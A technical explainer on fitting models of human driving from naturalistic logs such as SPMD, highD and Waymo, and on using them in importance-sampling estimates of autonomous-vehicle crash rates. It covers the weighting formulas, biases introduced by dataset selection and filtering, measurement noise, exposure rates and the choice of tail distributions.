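# Fitting models of human drivers from driving logs for accelerated crash-rate testing of autonomous vehicles

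## What the fitted traffic model contributes to a crash-rate estimate

Accelerated evaluation estimates how often an autonomous vehicle would crash without waiting for crashes to happen on the road. Engineers run the driving software in a simulation where modelled road users behave dangerously far more often than people do. They then scale each crash down to the frequency it would have in ordinary traffic, which they calculate using a probability model fitted to recordings of human driving.

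The vehicle under test is the autonomous vehicle whose crash rate is being estimated. A background vehicle is any other simulated road user. The nominal traffic model, written P, is the fitted probability distribution that represents how background vehicles behave in real traffic.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. They estimated that the system would crash about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the rate of an average human driver.

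### Why counting crashes takes too long

Human drivers have few crashes per mile. Zhao, Lam and colleagues' *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) calculates from US figures for 2013 that vehicles covered about 0.53 million miles for each police-reported crash and 99 million for each fatal one. The average licensed driver, who drives 14,012 miles a year, would have one reported crash in 38 years at that rate. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, again about 0.53 million miles per crash. Fatal crashes occurred about once every 91 million miles.

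Driving until the first crash would settle little, because a fleet with one crash on its record could easily have had none, or three. Zhao and colleagues give the number of independent trials, n, that a usable estimate needs:

n ≥ (z² / β²) · (1 − γ) / γ

Here γ is the probability of a crash in one trial, and β is the largest acceptable half-width of the confidence interval, as a fraction of γ. The value of z is 1.28 for 80% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. Zhao and colleagues use 80% confidence and β = 0.2, which makes the number of trials n about 41/γ. In practice, testers have to run trials until they have seen about 41 crashes.

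If each mile is one trial and the vehicle is as safe as the average human driver, observing 41 crashes takes about 22 million miles. Estimating the crash rate to within 10% at 95% confidence takes 384 crashes, or about 200 million miles. If only fatal crashes count, it takes 35 billion miles. These figures agree with Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety*, which estimates that hundreds of millions of miles are needed, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

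Simulation removes the danger but does not reduce n. In a naturalistic driving environment (NDE), a simulation whose background vehicles all follow P, crashes should be about as rare as they are on the road. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of two vehicles on a simulated highway, each test covering 400 metres. For one of the vehicles, plain simulation needed 43.9 million tests to bring the half-width down to 30%. This took about 19 hours on 500 processor cores, even though the vehicle was only a pair of standard driving formulas. Real driving software runs much more slowly. The roughly 3,500 laps of Mcity that Liu and colleagues ran with Autoware took about 936 hours on cloud servers. With acceleration, Feng and colleagues needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million.

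### The failure rate and the weights

Write x for everything the surrounding traffic does in one test: where the background vehicles start, how fast they travel, what they do next. P(x) is the probability of that traffic under the nominal model. Write c(x) for the chance that the vehicle under test crashes when it meets x. The failure rate is then

γ = Σ P(x) · c(x)

This is the average crash chance over all possible traffic, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For continuous quantities such as gap and speed, an integral replaces the sum. The rate γ is per whatever x describes, such as one cut-in or 400 metres of highway.

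The simulator and the driving software together determine c(x), while P(x) depends only on the recordings and the choices made in fitting a model to them.

Plain simulation draws x from P and counts crashes. Accelerated evaluation draws x from a different distribution, q, the sampling distribution, which is richer in danger. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

γ = Σ P(x) · c(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · c(x)

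The right-hand side is an average over tests drawn from q, in which each crash is weighted by P(x)/q(x), called the importance weight. To estimate this average by importance sampling, testers run n tests drawn from q, add up the weights of those that end in a crash, and divide by n.

The division works only if q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) · c(x) is above zero, which means q must be able to produce every failure that P can. Feng and colleagues state the condition this way. Zhao and colleagues give the same condition in their formula, but the sentence introducing it swaps the two distributions. Nobody knows in advance which traffic will make an unfamiliar vehicle fail, so Feng and colleagues mix some of P into q, which guarantees that q can produce anything P can.

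Changing the sampling distribution q cannot correct for traffic that the fitted model P leaves out. Where P(x) is zero, the weight is zero, so a crash in that traffic adds nothing to the estimate however often it happens in the simulation. For example, the background vehicles in Feng and colleagues' highway model are limited to accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s², while Zhao and colleagues assumed that a production car's automatic emergency brake reaches −10 m/s² on a high-grip road. The highway failure rate therefore omits any crash that requires the car ahead to brake at −6 m/s².

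### Three kinds of cut-in

An example with invented numbers shows how P and q affect the crash-rate estimate. In a cut-in, a background vehicle changes lanes into the space ahead of the vehicle under test. Suppose there are only three kinds of cut-in.

| Cut-in | P | Chance of a crash | P × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.989 | 0 | 0 |
| Tight | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Very tight | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

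The last column sums to a failure rate of 0.00006 per cut-in, or six crashes per 100,000 cut-ins. By the formula above, plain simulation would need about 684,000 cut-ins to estimate this rate to within 20% at 80% confidence.

The next table shows the contributions when the testers draw from q instead, for two choices of q, A and B. Each contribution is q times the weight times the chance of a crash.

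| Cut-in | q (A) | Weight | Contribution | q (B) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.25 | 3.956 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.648 | 0 |
| Tight | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.00001 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| Very tight | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

About one simulated cut-in in 40 ends in a crash under A, and about one in 98 under B. After weighting, both give an expected answer of 0.00006. Zhao and colleagues' version of the formula for weighted tests puts the number of simulated cut-ins needed at about 5,700 for A and 8,500 for B. A poor q takes more computer time but doesn't change the expected answer, provided q can produce every failure.

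If q breaks the coverage condition, the estimate converges to the wrong value. For example, if testers split their draws evenly between safe and tight cut-ins and never try a very tight one, their estimate converges to 0.00001, a sixth of the correct value. The confidence interval still shrinks as they add draws, and nothing in the output shows the error.

Now suppose q stays fixed but P changes, so that very tight cut-ins make up 0.002 of the total, twice the earlier share, and safe ones make up correspondingly less. The failure rate becomes 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011, an increase of 83%. Under A, the only relevant change is that the weight on very tight cut-ins rises from 0.002 to 0.004. The tests and crashes are the same as before, so the testers don't need to rerun any simulations, but they also can't use the simulations to tell which of the two values of P is right.

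An error of that size can arise by chance alone. If the true share of very tight cut-ins is 0.001, a recording with 10,000 cut-ins would contain ten of them on average, but the count could fall anywhere from 4 to 17 (a 95% range). Plugging those counts into P gives failure rates from 0.00003 to 0.000095, a threefold spread that doesn't include uncertainty about what shape of distribution to fit.

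### What "unbiased" means here

Papers on accelerated evaluation often describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions the weighted estimate averages out to γ. Because γ is defined by P, the estimate is unbiased relative to P, and the proof of unbiasedness doesn't show whether P resembles real traffic.

The usual check, which compares crash rates from the plain and accelerated simulations, has the same limit. Feng and colleagues ran two vehicles in both, and each vehicle's two crash rates agreed. For one vehicle they also compared five types of crash separately, and the results agreed within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that they computed the weights correctly. But both simulations draw on the same fitted traffic model, P. If the fit had given every dangerous manoeuvre half its true frequency, both simulations would have produced crash rates that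 were too low, and the rates would still have agreed.

Evidence about P has to come from outside the simulation. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that, for an unbiased crash rate, both the behaviour of the simulated drivers and the frequency of their crashes should match real data. In Part II they report 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Some of that agreement results from tuning, because they had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors towards crash statistics.

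Running more simulations does not correct an error in P. In *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) split the variance of the estimate into two parts. One part comes from running only n simulations and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The other comes from fitting P to a finite amount of data and does not shrink as n grows. The confidence interval that testers normally report includes only the simulation part.

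Huang and colleagues tested such an interval on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5. They estimated the mean and spread from data, as one would with driving records, and computed the usual 95% interval. It contained the true probability in 2% of repetitions with 100 data points and in only 19% with 10,000. Intervals that allowed for the fitting error contained it about 95% of the time.

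That problem involves values very far out in the tail, where a distribution's rare extremes lie, and their driving example is milder. They fitted a cut-in model to 12,304 recorded lane changes and ran 100,000 accelerated simulations. Allowing for fitting error raised the upper end of the crash-rate interval by a factor of about 1.5. Even this wider interval is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family they chose to fit. If that family has the wrong shape in the tail, the interval doesn't account for the resulting error.

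This matters more when the crash rates being compared are close. Autoware's estimated rate is a thousand times the human one, so a factor-of-two error in P would still leave it far higher. Feng and colleagues' first vehicle averaged 513,000 miles per crash, which they judged similar to the 479,000 for human drivers on US highways. That 7% gap is far smaller than the change produced by doubling one rare entry in the cut-in example.

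### Encounter models and step-by-step models

The two kinds of nominal traffic model differ in how much of the traffic they treat as random. One kind, the encounter model, is a probability distribution over the starting conditions of one short event. Zhao and colleagues describe a cut-in by three numbers at the moment the other car crosses the lane marking: its speed, the gap between the two vehicles, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The simulation draws these numbers once. The other car then holds its speed, and the outcome depends on how the vehicle under test responds. Liu and colleagues use only the starting gap and relative speed, in a pass-or-fail test that doesn't produce a crash rate.

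An encounter model gives a failure rate per encounter. Multiplying that by the exposure rate, the number of such encounters per mile driven, gives a failure rate per mile. In the recordings that Zhao and colleagues used, a car cut in with the gap closing once every 7.64 miles. At that rate, the invented figure of 0.00006 crashes per cut-in becomes one crash in about 127,000 miles. The exposure rate also comes from the recordings, and an error in it changes the per-mile figure by the same proportion.

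A step-by-step model is a model of a driver. At every time step it gives the probability of each possible action in the current situation, and the simulation draws one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, built one for a single car ahead of the vehicle under test. Every 0.3 seconds they drew a new acceleration for that car from a normal distribution whose mean depended on its current speed and acceleration, for up to 119 steps. Feng and colleagues did it for a whole highway, where each background vehicle chose once a second among 33 actions: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. The probability of a complete test is then a product:

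P(x) = P(s₀) · P(u₀ | s₀) · P(u₁ | s₁) · P(u₂ | s₂) · …

Here s₀ is the starting state of the traffic, s₁, s₂ and so on are its states at later steps, and each u is the set of actions the background vehicles take at that step. The importance weight is also a product, with one ratio per step, and the ratio is 1 wherever q does not change the natural probabilities. Feng and colleagues altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the vehicle under test and call the result a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE).

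Step-by-step models can represent how a vehicle's own driving affects how often dangerous situations arise, which encounter models leave out. As Liu and colleagues point out, a vehicle that lingers in other drivers' blind spots causes more cut-ins. An encounter model starts when the cut-in does, so careful and careless vehicles face the same number of cut-ins. Simulating continuous traffic also yields a crash rate per mile without a separate exposure rate.

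The drawback is that errors multiply. In an encounter model, halving the probability of one kind of cut-in halves that cut-in's contribution to the failure rate. In a step-by-step model, if a crash requires ten consecutive actions by another driver and each is modeled as 10% too unlikely, the estimated crash frequency is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the true one. The errors won't always go in the same direction, because the probabilities at each step must sum to one, so making one action too rare makes another too common. But a 10% error in the probability of one action at one step can go unnoticed in a comparison of average speeds and gaps.

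## Choosing driving logs and extracting encounters from them

Encounter models and step-by-step models are both fitted to logs of ordinary driving. Each log covers only certain roads, weather and drivers, and analysts discard part of it before fitting a model. P therefore lacks any behaviour that the logs didn't record or the analysts discarded.

### What the main sources record

Cars with onboard sensors give the longest records. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment (SPMD) followed 2,842 vehicles around Ann Arbor, Michigan, for more than two years. Only 98 of them, all sedans, had the recorder and camera that Zhao and colleagues used to measure the gap to a car cutting in. A second Michigan programme, the Integrated Vehicle Based Safety System (IVBSS), gave each of 108 drivers a radar-equipped car for six weeks. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for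 Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) builds a highway traffic model from both datasets. The drivers chose their own trips, and the logs include mileage, so encounter counts can be converted into rates per mile. However, the drivers knew they were being recorded, and volunteers may not drive like everyone else.

Drones avoid that problem, because drivers can hardly see them. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, filmed highways near Cologne from a hovering drone. The camera recorded every vehicle in both directions, but only along 420 metres of road, so the median vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds. The team flew only on sunny, windless days between 8 am and 5 pm. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) drew test scenarios from highD for a regulation covering speeds up to 60 km/h, but found that most of the driving was faster. The rounD dataset, also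 filmed from the air, covers three German roundabouts and contains no collisions, according to *How Do Drivers Behave at Roundabouts in a Mixed Traffic?* (2023).

Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset come from the sensors of autonomous vehicles in American cities. Both consist of short clips chosen for training software to predict how traffic will move. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, picked crowded and unusual scenes because "much of driving is boring." Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, searched a far larger body of Waymo driving for merges, lane changes, turns across traffic, close proximity and high accelerations.

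Fixed roadside sensors record one stretch of road permanently and in most weather. Krajewski and colleagues note that vehicles passing close to the sensor hide others, and that drivers may mistake the sensor for an enforcement camera and behave differently. The related NGSIM dataset comes from cameras that the US Department of Transportation put on tall buildings in 2005 and 2006. Its tracking often fails where one camera's view meets the next. The raw data contain collisions that never happened and accelerations no car could produce, and filtering cannot correct all of these errors.

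In the table, rounD's size comes from the review *Car-Following Models* (2023), and its sampling rate and error come from *Maneuver-based Anchor Trajectory Hypotheses at Roundabouts* (2021). The other figures come from the papers already named.

| Source | Place | Amount | Samples per second | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPMD | Ann Arbor | 34.9 million miles | 10 | About 5% of the gap at 45 m, 10% at 90 m |
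| IVBSS | Michigan | 108 drivers, six weeks each | 10 | – |
| highD | Six sites near Cologne | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles, 45,000 km | 25 | Under 3 cm on average |
| rounD | Three roundabouts around Aachen | 6 hours, 13,746 road users | 25 | Typically under 10 cm |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | 250,000 clips of 11 s (763 hours) | 10 | – |
| Waymo | Six US cities | 104,000 clips of 20 s (574 hours) | 10 | Similar to human labelling |
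| NGSIM highways | Two sites in California | 1.5 hours, 9,206 vehicles, 5,071 km | About 10 | Frequent gross errors |

For a crash rate, the way the clips were chosen matters more than the centimetres. Let s(x) be the chance that the curators kept an encounter of type x. The share of that type in the published clips is then

f(x) = P(x) · s(x) / Σ P(x) · s(x)

and someone who fits a distribution to the clips gets f instead of P. Take the invented cut-ins of the previous section, where very tight ones made up 0.001 of the total. If the curators were five times as likely to keep a very tight one, its share in the clips would be about 0.005, and the computed failure rate would be 0.00026 per cut-in, over four times the correct 0.00006. Dividing by s(x) would undo this, but estimating s(x) takes the unselected driving from which the clips came. The clips can't supply an exposure rate either,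 since many of them are there precisely because they contain an encounter.

Even so, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2 as the natural distribution for their cut-in test. This does limited harm in a pass-or-fail test, but if the same distribution were used to calculate a crash rate, the curators' preferences would affect the result.

### Turning a log into a list of encounters

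Researchers first define the encounters they want to extract from the logs. Zhao and colleagues count a lane change when another vehicle crosses the lane marking into the recording car's path. Krajewski and colleagues also require the vehicle to stay in its new lane.

The analyst must also choose when to measure a cut-in. Zhao and colleagues measure when the centre line of the cutting-in car crosses the lane marking, taking the gap from that car's rear edge to the front of the car behind. Liu and colleagues measure earlier, when the cutting-in car first moves sideways. The gap and the time to collision (TTC) can differ between these two moments. Suppose the gap is closing at 3 m/s and the cutting-in car takes two seconds to drift to the marking. A gap of 24 metres and a TTC of 8 seconds at the first sideways movement become 18 metres and 6 seconds at the marking. Now suppose the analyst fits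 P to the values at the marking but starts the simulation at the first sideways movement. Unless the vehicle under test slows before the car reaches the marking, the TTC will have fallen to 4 seconds by then, making the simulated cut-in harsher than the recorded one.

Zhao and colleagues then keep only events in which both vehicles travel at between 2 and 40 m/s and the gap is between 0.1 and 75 metres, which leaves 403,581 lane changes. They fit their distributions of speed, gap and TTC to the 173,692 of these (43%) in which the gap was closing.

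Cleaning the logs removes more data. Yan and colleagues cut their logs into trajectories and require each to last over three seconds, have no break longer than two seconds, and keep the same identification for every surrounding vehicle. They also discard trajectories with severe oscillations in speed or position. These rules are sensible, but they probably remove abrupt maneuvers more often than ordinary driving. A car that darts through a gap may be in view for less than three seconds, and a sensor is more likely to lose track of a vehicle that moves abruptly.

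Keeping only lane changes that were recorded from start to finish favours quick ones. The highD dataset contains more than 11,000 lane changes, but only 5,600 take place entirely within the camera's view, and Krajewski and colleagues base their lane-change statistics on those. At 120 km/h, a car crosses the view in 12.6 seconds. If it crosses a lane marking at a random point in that time, the camera captures all of a four-second lane change about 68% of the time, but all of an eight-second one only about 37% of the time.

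### From crashes per encounter to crashes per mile

The last step is to count the encounters, which gives the exposure rate. Zhao and colleagues derive theirs from 1,325,964 miles of recordings:

1,325,964 / 173,592 = 7.64 miles per closing cut-in

The count in this formula is 100 lower than the 173,692 given earlier in the paper, and one of the two is presumably a misprint. With 173,692 the answer is 7.63, so the discrepancy has no practical effect.

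To see the conversion at work, take their simulated car with automatic emergency braking. They put the natural driving needed to measure its crash rate at 47.1 million miles. Their stopping rule requires about 41 crashes, so this implies roughly one cut-in crash per 1.15 million miles, or one per 150,000 closing cut-ins:

(1 / 150,000) / 7.64 ≈ 1 / 1,150,000 crashes per mile

The encounter count and the crash chance have to refer to the same set of encounters. The crash chance of one in 150,000 applies only to closing cut-ins. Counting all 403,581 lane changes gives one encounter per 3.29 miles, which would predict a crash every 495,000 miles, 2.3 times the correct rate.

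Using 7.64 is correct only if the 229,889 discarded lane changes never lead to a crash. Written out in full, with N for the number of encounters, γ for the crash chance in each and M for the miles driven,

crashes per mile = (N_closing · γ_closing + N_other · γ_other) / M

and the calculation sets γ_other to zero. Inside the simulation this is reasonable, since the other car holds its speed after the lane change and a gap that is opening will normally go on opening. On a real road, a driver may cut in at a higher speed and then brake for a queue. If the discarded encounters were a tenth as dangerous as the closing ones, the crash rate per mile would rise by 13%.

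The same assumption applies to every encounter missing from the count. The filter excludes cut-ins in slow traffic, below its minimum speed, and the camera will have missed some others, such as where lane markings had worn away. The miles on which these encounters occurred presumably stay in M. If the camera missed one in ten closing cut-ins, and those were as dangerous as the rest, the estimate per mile would be 10% too low.

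If the 173,692 events were independent, the 95% margin on the count would be about half a percent. They are not fully independent, because they come from a small fleet in one city, but the choice of which events to count still affects the total far more than chance does.

### Filters as conditions on the result

Yan and colleagues kept only daytime driving on dry roads at 20 to 40 m/s (45 to 89 mph), which left about 8,200 hours. A crash rate from the resulting traffic model applies to fast, daytime highway driving on dry roads, and anyone who quotes it should state those conditions.

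The three conditions matter most when the vehicle is compared with human drivers, because crash statistics usually include night and rain. In an invented example, if 70% of highway miles meet the three conditions and the crash rate on the other 30% is three times as high, the rate over all miles is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times the rate under the conditions. A vehicle exactly as safe as a human driver would appear 1.6 times as safe, because the simulation left out the miles with higher crash rates.

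Yan and colleagues also restrict accelerations to between −4 and 2 m/s², the same range as in Feng and colleagues' highway model, and leave out states from which a crash is inevitable. The acceleration limit may exclude some real braking. In the cut-ins that Liu and colleagues took from Argoverse 2, about 1% of decelerations were harder than 4.41 m/s². The true share is probably smaller because those clips over-represent unusual driving, but braking harder than 4 m/s² is not exceptionally rare.

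The amount of driving left after filtering is also small for studying crashes. At 20 to 40 m/s, 8,200 hours of driving covers 370,000 to 730,000 miles, in which average drivers would have about one police-reported crash. The 45,000 km (28,000 miles) in highD correspond to about a twentieth of a crash. Logs of this size describe ordinary driving in great detail, but modellers have to extrapolate almost all of the behaviour that produces crashes.

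### Measurement noise and smoothing

Sensor error makes rare values look more common than they are. Suppose a driver's accelerations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the sensor adds independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². The measured values then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04 m/s². This 4% increase would be hard to notice in a plot, but it doubles the measured share of braking harder than 4 m/s², from 32 to 64 in a million.

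Noise also grows when analysts calculate acceleration from positions. If each frame has an independent position error of 3 cm, similar to the average error in highD, differencing the positions twice at 25 frames per second produces an acceleration error of about 46 m/s², nearly five times the acceleration of gravity. Such values are unusable raw, so every trajectory dataset of this kind goes through smoothing.

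Smoothing has the opposite effect on the tail. A one-second moving average turns half a second of braking at 8 m/s² into a peak of 4 m/s². The methods in use are more sophisticated, but they also assume that real motion changes gradually. Krajewski and colleagues refine each track with a smoother that assumes constant acceleration and uses both earlier and later frames. For the Waymo data, Ettinger and colleagues process whole tracks after the drive to get boxes that move consistently. They compared the positions with human-drawn labels and found similar errors. That comparison tests only position, so a track can pass it and still understate brief, hard braking.

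Yan and colleagues apply a moving average to the table of action probabilities that they build from the trajectories. This moves some probability from common actions to their rarer neighbours. Noise may thus make a fitted tail too heavy, smoothing the tracks may make it too light, and smoothing the probabilities may make it slightly heavier. Without an independent measurement of the same traffic, the net direction of the error is unknown.

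The effect of measurement error in SPMD depends on which variable the analyst fits. The range error is 10% at 90 metres (9 metres) and 5% at 45 metres (2.25 metres), so it quadruples when the distance doubles. If that pattern continues at shorter distances, the error at 20 metres is under half a metre, so the gaps that matter for crashes are probably quite accurate. But TTC also depends on the closing speed, and when that speed is small, a moderate error in it can produce an alarmingly short TTC where there was no danger.

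### Checking Waymo's dataset against an independent recording

In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the March 2023 release of the Waymo dataset with independent measurements, which most datasets lack. They collected these measurements in January 2023, using a helicopter with an 8K camera to follow driverless vehicles through Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in clear weather. They compared the two sets of trajectories in three situations: queues moving off at a green light, vehicles braking to a stop behind another car, and lane changes.

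They first estimated their measurement error. They chose 40 landmarks along a 2.2-kilometre road, such as the tips of painted arrows, and compared the distances vehicles appeared to travel between them with distances on satellite images. The along-road error had a standard deviation of 1.08 metres, which implies a standard deviation of 1.52 metres for the error in the spacing between two vehicles. For queues, they read the start times directly from the video, with negligible error.

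For braking and lane changes they corrected the comparison with a method called simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX). It works by making the data worse in a controlled way:

1. Calculate the difference between a Phoenix trajectory and a Waymo one as recorded.
2. Add artificial noise to the Phoenix trajectory, first with the same variance as the measured error and then with twice that variance, and recalculate the difference each time.
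3. Fit a quadratic curve through the three results and extend it back to the point where the total error would be zero.

If T₀, T₁ and T₂ are the three differences, the corrected value is 3T₀ − 3T₁ + T₂. For example, differences of 1.00, 1.10 and 1.18 give 0.88. The differences came from dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of two trajectories to align them before comparing them, so a late reaction alone doesn't count as different behaviour.

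After correction, the Phoenix trajectories still differed from the Waymo ones by more than the Waymo ones differed from each other. For braking, the team compared 38 Phoenix episodes with 775 from Waymo, and none of 5,000 random reshufflings of the labels produced as large a gap. For lane changes, they compared 13 Phoenix episodes with 200 from Waymo, and the p-value was 0.0086. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo dataset under-represents short headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) and sharp braking, and that models fitted to it may understate risk.

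That conclusion has weaker support for a nominal traffic model, because both tests concern autonomous vehicles and the background vehicles in P are mostly human-driven. The one direct comparison of human drivers, 110 headways from queues in Phoenix against 1,788 from Waymo, found no significant difference (p = 0.125). Zhang and colleagues did find longer human headways in the Waymo data than in a 2005 traffic-camera study, with the second car in the queue following the first after an average of 2.89 seconds, compared with 2.31. But the older study covered three other intersections two decades ago, so smoothing is only one possible explanation.

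The tests on autonomous vehicles also have problems. The reshuffling treats 29,450 pairwise differences as separate observations, although they all involve the same 38 braking episodes, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The artificial noise is independent from one frame to the next, while Zhang and colleagues describe the real error as smooth and correlated. Waymo's software may have changed between the two recordings, since Ettinger and colleagues had already described the dataset in 2021. The Waymo clips also come from six cities, only one of which is Phoenix.

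The warning is limited, but it still matters because hard braking and short headways are what a crash-rate model most needs to get right. The only independent check among these datasets found too little of both. Selecting clips for high accelerations, as Ettinger and colleagues did, therefore doesn't guarantee an excess of dangerous behaviour. An analyst who uses these clips cannot assume that any error in the estimated crash rate will be on the high side.

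### Using a model in another city

Traffic differs between places in ways that change the crash rate. Krajewski and colleagues count 0.10 lane changes per vehicle in highD, recorded near Cologne, and 0.45 in NGSIM, recorded in California. That is about one lane change every 4 km in highD and one every 1.2 km in NGSIM. If each lane change carried the same risk, the crash rate per mile from lane changes would be over three times as high at the Californian sites. Some of this difference reflects the road more than the driver. The Californian highways had five or six lanes in each direction and dense traffic, with no vehicle averaging over 75 km/h, while the German ones had two or three lanes and typical car speeds of 120 km/h.

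The mix of road users also varies between cities. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit, and they expect pedestrians to behave differently in the two cities. A model fitted to logs from Detroit would be based on very little data about how motorcyclists ride.

Testers nevertheless combine data from different places, usually because no single place has all the data they need. For their tests in Ann Arbor, Liu and colleagues took cut-ins from the six Argoverse cities and roundabout behaviour from rounD, a German dataset. They grade each test by comparing how hard the vehicle must brake with how hard human drivers brake. In rounD, the hardest 1% of braking by drivers merging into a roundabout exceeds 5.59 m/s², so a test that requires braking at 5 m/s² counts as medium risk. If drivers in Ann Arbor almost never brake that hard at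 roundabouts, the same test should count as high risk.

Part of a model can be adapted cheaply. The exposure rate needs only a local count, and a few thousand miles of driving would give several hundred closing cut-ins. The mix of speeds is also easy to replace. This matters because, in Zhao and colleagues' data, cut-ins at higher speeds tended to have a longer TTC, while the gap hardly depended on speed. If z stands for conditions such as speed and traffic density, the adapted model is

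P_new(x) = Σ P_old(x | z) · P_new(z)

The formula keeps the old behaviour within each condition and changes only how often the condition occurs. It is right if drivers in both cities behave alike at the same speed and density, which is the assumption in doubt.

Checking the tail takes far more driving. To observe ten cut-ins of a kind that makes up 0.1% of the total, testers need about 10,000 closing cut-ins, or 76,000 miles on local roads at Ann Arbor's rate. With a smaller sample, they can confirm that typical gaps and speeds match those in the new city but still know very little about the encounters that cause crashes there.

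## Fitting distributions to one type of encounter

Encounter models are the simplest nominal traffic models to fit. Zhao and colleagues' cut-in model describes each encounter by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision (TTC). Their logs contain 173,692 closing cut-ins for estimating how often each value occurs. Almost all were harmless, so a distribution fitted to all of them mostly reflects harmless driving, but the crash rate depends on a few extreme cases, some of them probably more extreme than any in the logs.

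### The cut-in model step by step

Zhao and colleagues draw the speed of the cutting-in car directly from the recorded values instead of fitting a formula to them. The recorded speeds have one peak for local roads and another for highways.

The model uses the reciprocals of the gap and the TTC. A gap of 50 metres becomes 0.02 per metre, and a gap of 5 metres becomes 0.2. A TTC of 10 seconds becomes 0.1 per second, and a TTC of 1 second becomes 1. Dangerous encounters then fall in the upper tail, the part that standard distributions describe most flexibly. A car that is barely closing, with a TTC of several minutes, gets a harmless value near zero.

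A standard software package compared 17 families of distribution for 1/gap, and Zhao and colleagues chose the generalised Pareto. Under it, the chance that 1/gap exceeds x is

P(1/gap > x) = [1 + k · (x − θ) / σ]^(−1/k)

where θ is the smallest possible value and σ sets the scale. The shape k controls how slowly the tail falls. As k approaches zero the formula becomes an exponential, and larger values make extremes more common. Xu, Zou and Sun (2018), in *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios*, fitted the same formula to 32,104 cut-ins in Shanghai and found k = 0.1987, σ = 0.0180 and θ = 0.0133. With those values, 18% of gaps are under 20 metres, 3.4% are under 10 metres and 0.36% are under 5 metres.

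Zhao and colleagues truncate the distribution at gaps of 75 metres and 0.1 metres, the limits they used to select events. Truncation sets the probability outside the limits to zero and scales up the rest to keep the total at one. The lower limit hardly changes the fitted probabilities, since the Shanghai fit puts only about one gap in 20 billion below 0.1 metres. But it means that a sideswipe has zero probability under P, because a car that crosses the marking while still partly alongside has no positive gap.

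For 1/TTC, Zhao and colleagues use an exponential distribution whose mean λ depends on the speed v of the cutting-in car:

P(1/TTC > y | v) = exp(−y / λ(v))

The mean, λ, falls as speed rises. They estimate it for several speed intervals, draw straight lines between the results and extend the lines to speeds outside that range. Small errors in λ have large effects in the tail of the distribution. For example, if λ is 0.1 per second, raising it by 10% makes a TTC under one second 2.5 times as likely.

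The simulation then generates a cut-in in four steps:

1. Draw the speed of the cutting-in car from the recorded speeds.
2. Draw 1/gap from the Pareto distribution.
3. Draw 1/TTC from the exponential distribution for that speed.
4. Divide the gap by the TTC to get the closing speed, and add this to the other car's speed to get the speed of the vehicle under test.

If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, the gap is 25 metres and the TTC is 5 seconds, then the closing speed is 5 m/s, so the vehicle under test starts at 25 m/s.

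This procedure treats the gap as independent of speed, and the TTC as independent of the gap once the speed is known. Zhao and colleagues base both assumptions on plots in which the distributions look similar across groups. They also assume that the other car holds its speed after the cut-in. If it brakes instead, a mild encounter can become dangerous within seconds. For example, a gap of 20 metres closing at 2 m/s gives a TTC of 10 seconds. If the other car brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds and the vehicle under test doesn't react, the gap shrinks to 8 metres and the TTC to 0.8 seconds. Many drivers speed up after cutting in, which has the opposite effect, so it's unclear whether the assumption raises or lowers the crash rate.

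### Exponential or Pareto

Using the software, Zhao and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution could also describe 1/TTC. Its score on the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) differed from the exponential's by 0.23%, and they chose the exponential for simplicity. This may be the most important choice in the model, because crashes in their accelerated tests depended mainly on the TTC and very little on the gap.

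BIC measures how well a distribution fits, with a penalty for complexity:

BIC = m · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here m is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of events and L is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted distribution gives to the whole dataset. A lower score is better. With 173,692 events, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 12 points.

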